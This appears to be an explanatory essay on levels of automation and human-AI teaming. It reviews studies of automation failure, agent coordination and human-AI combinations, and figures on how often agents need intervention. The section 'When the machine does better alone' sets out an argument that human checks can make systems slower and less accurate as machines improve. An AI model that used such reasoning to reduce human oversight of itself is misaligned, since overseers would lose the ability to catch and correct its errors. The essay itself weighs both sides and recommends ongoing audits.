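*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, compares designs by degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine takes over later stages of the work or acts at a higher level within a stage.

As the degree of automation rose, people generally performed better and had a lower workload while the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when a design went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them. In the invoice office, highlighting a mismatch would help staff analyse information, while recommending payment would be choosing an action for them.

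An earlier experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris produced a similar pattern. People worked with different levels of automation until it failed, and those who had used full automation did worst afterwards. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, includes these 1995 results in a review of cockpit automation.

A designer can weigh the two effects against each other. Let f be the share of tasks in which the automation fails, g the time that more automation saves when it works, and L the extra time people lose when it fails. More automation pays if:

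(1 − f) × g > f × L, which is the same as f < g / (g + L)

If an autonomous design saves two minutes on a normal task but adds an hour after a failure, it saves time overall as long as it fails on fewer than about 3% of tasks.

Making the automation more reliable lowers f but may also raise L. Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more reliable and capable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. If L rises from 60 minutes to 400 because people have lost the habit of checking, the acceptable failure rate drops from 3% to 0.5%. A sufficiently reliable system still passes the test, and it may do the job better than its overseers would, even if they are poor at recovering from its rare failures.

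### Raising autonomy without support for teamwork

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested whether more autonomy can hurt a team even when the machine makes no mistakes. They used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams, in which a person and a software agent collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in their current room.

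The 24 participants, students at Delft University of Technology, played once under each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the person commanded | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Which room to search |
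| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Which room to search, which colour to work on, and whether to search or deliver |

The agent remembered everything it had seen and never made an error. It reported when it had finished an assigned task but gave no other information, so in condition 4 it could head for a red block without its partner knowing.

As the researchers expected, participants found the agent less demanding with each increase in autonomy, and they gave it fewer commands. They also found it harder to know what the agent was doing and would do next. Both trends were statistically significant.

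The effect on speed was unclear. Teams were fastest on average at an intermediate level, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from one game to the next, while a typical duplicated effort wasted perhaps 30 seconds. The researchers add that condition 4 was not the fastest for 83% of participants, or 20 people. With four conditions, chance alone would give 75%, or 18 people.

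There is better evidence of poor coordination in condition 4. The agent got in its partner's way at the doors far more often than in any other condition. The two players also wasted time holding blocks of the same colour, since the team never needed two. Teams misplaced ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them in condition 4, too few to prove much. The agent was idle for much less time in condition 4, but this did not help the team finish sooner.

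Participants preferred condition 3. When asked which team had performed best, 63% chose it and 17% chose condition 4. One explained that the agent in condition 3 was "automatic, but still have control".

The experiment shows that taking away commands can reduce the work of managing an agent while making it harder to work with. It doesn't show that a fully autonomous agent must be a bad partner, because the researchers deliberately didn't test one that shared what it knew. A message such as "fetching the red block" might have prevented most of the duplicated effort.

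*RT4T*, a later paper by the same group, describes what people do in this game when they can talk. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight. About 60% of their communication was reports on progress and block locations, which the rules did not require. As the order of the blocks became more demanding, progress reports came to dominate. The silent agent in condition 4 gave its partner almost none of this information.

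Shah (2011) came closer to testing the missing combination. Some people worked with robots controlled by Chaski, a program that imitated how effective human teams coordinate. Others worked with robots that they had to command aloud, step by step. Chaski reduced the time people spent idle by 85%. Its robots were both more independent and better coordinated than the commanded ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of independence and coordination, but it shows that a designer can increase both together.

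### When the machine does better alone

Coordinating with a person is worth the effort only if the person adds something. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most direct test of whether people usually do. It covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

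On average, people and AI systems together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations, but results varied widely between tasks. In one experiment, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, people correctly identified birds in photographs 81% of the time, an AI system 73%, and the two together 90%.

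Across the experiments, combinations of people and AI systems tended to perform better when the people were better than the AI system, and worse when the AI system was better. They also tended to perform worse on tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, though few experiments had tried them.

A little arithmetic shows why help can hurt. Suppose a machine is right in a share a of cases. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones, and mistakenly changes a share w of the right ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

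a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

If a person corrects half of a machine's errors and spoils only 3% of its right answers, she raises the accuracy of a machine that is right 75% of the time to about 85%. But she slightly lowers the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time, to 94.7%. Her ability is the same in both cases, but the better machine leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The company also has to pay for her time.

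The best argument for autonomy is that a designer who adds a human check because it seems prudent may get a slower system that makes more mistakes. This argument gets stronger as machines improve. People missed many of Magentic-UI's mistakes despite its approval steps, and such a step can be harmful if everyone believes it is catching these errors.

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed predate agents that work for hours, and in many of them the AI system only advised a person on a single decision. Newer tests of agents fit the same reasoning. Magentic-UI did better with a simulated user, whose human-written plan provided knowledge it lacked. In CooperBench, pairs of equally able agents did worse than one agent doing the whole job. Neither test included people, but they suggest that a partner helps by contributing missing knowledge, and that dividing work between equals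 may only add coordination work.

Sometimes people can't help in time, however much they know. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing distant spacecraft. Signals to and from Earth took so long that a spacecraft waiting for instructions could not have dealt with an urgent fault. Bradshaw and colleagues also accept that there can be good reasons to minimise human involvement in some manufacturing jobs.

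### How often agents still need people

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong or to reach a decision that only its user can make. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it covers only successful tasks. It also doesn't distinguish between a person rescuing a failing run and a person supplying a password. These would lead to different designs, because giving the agent permission could remove the need for someone to supply a password but not the need for someone to rescue a failing run.

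In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, from earlier in 2026, experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. Most turns are short and long jobs contain many of them, so this seemingly much lower rate of intervention could still mean that many long jobs are interrupted. If every turn had an independent 9% chance of an interruption, a job of eight turns would have a 53% chance of at least one. The two companies measured different products in different ways, so this calculation shows only that their figures are compatible.

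Both figures measure what people did, which can differ from what the agents needed. A user may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway, or fail to interrupt one that is going wrong. A company should therefore compare results on the same tasks with and without supervisors before it treats a low number of interruptions as a reason to remove them.

### New scales for AI agents

Language-model agents have led to new autonomy scales. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes one that goes from no AI to AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The levels are separate from a system's ability. A more capable system makes higher levels possible, but people still choose which one to use.

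Feng and colleagues' later scale grades agents by the user's role and reverses some of the names used in *Levels of AGI*. Its "consultant" is the user, whom the agent asks for advice, whereas the consultant in *Levels of AGI* is the AI system. The label "consultant-level" would therefore mean quite different things if a company used it to advertise an agent.

The older scale lists only what the computer does, a weakness that both newer scales correct by naming its relationship with a person. *Autonomy Reconsidered* finds that many definitions of autonomy similarly combine what a robot can do with how far it relies on a human partner. The new levels help set expectations and permissions. For example, a firm could decide that no agent may move money unless a user has at least the role of approver.

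The levels of automation don't specify what the approver has to see. The invoice clerk would be an approver at level 5 whether her screen showed the original order beside each invoice or only a button marked "Pay". Designers who have picked a level still need something like an interdependence table to work out such requirements.

### Where each approach fits

The table compares the conditions that favour a machine working alone with those that favour joint work.

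| Condition | Machine alone | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The machine has what the task requires. | The person knows things the machine can't find out. |
| Errors | The machine makes few, and people are poor at spotting them. | Each catches errors that the other misses. |
| Time | The machine must act before a person could respond. | There is time to consult. |
| Goals | They stay fixed, and software can test the result. | They change, or people discover them during the work. |
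| Consequences | Someone can detect and reverse a mistake cheaply. | A mistake is hard to notice or undo. |
| Structure | The work has few handovers. | Each party's next step depends on the other's last one. |

A task can meet conditions in both columns. The spacecraft had to act alone because of the delay, even though some mistakes would have been impossible to undo. Its designers could do the joint work before launch, by agreeing on limits and testing responses. A military drone that loses its radio link is in a similar position. If it returns to base automatically, its operators can predict what it will do while they can't see or direct it.

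Most jobs contain some parts that are best left to the machine and others that are best shared with a person. Johnson and colleagues accept that an agent needs some autonomy to be a useful partner, since one that can do nothing without help is a burden. In the robotics challenge, their team left balance to the robot, while the robot and its operator shared the positioning of its hand. An autonomy-centred analysis works well for finding parts like balance, where human help would add little, but less well for finding what the robot and operator need from each other in the parts they share.

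The invoice office could let its agent read and compare every invoice, and pay routine ones from established suppliers without a veto. For disputed deliveries and new suppliers, the clerk and the agent each have information that the other lacks, so they should decide together. The company would also need to check a sample of the routine payments from time to time, because otherwise nobody would find out if a change at a supplier or an update to the agent had made them less routine.
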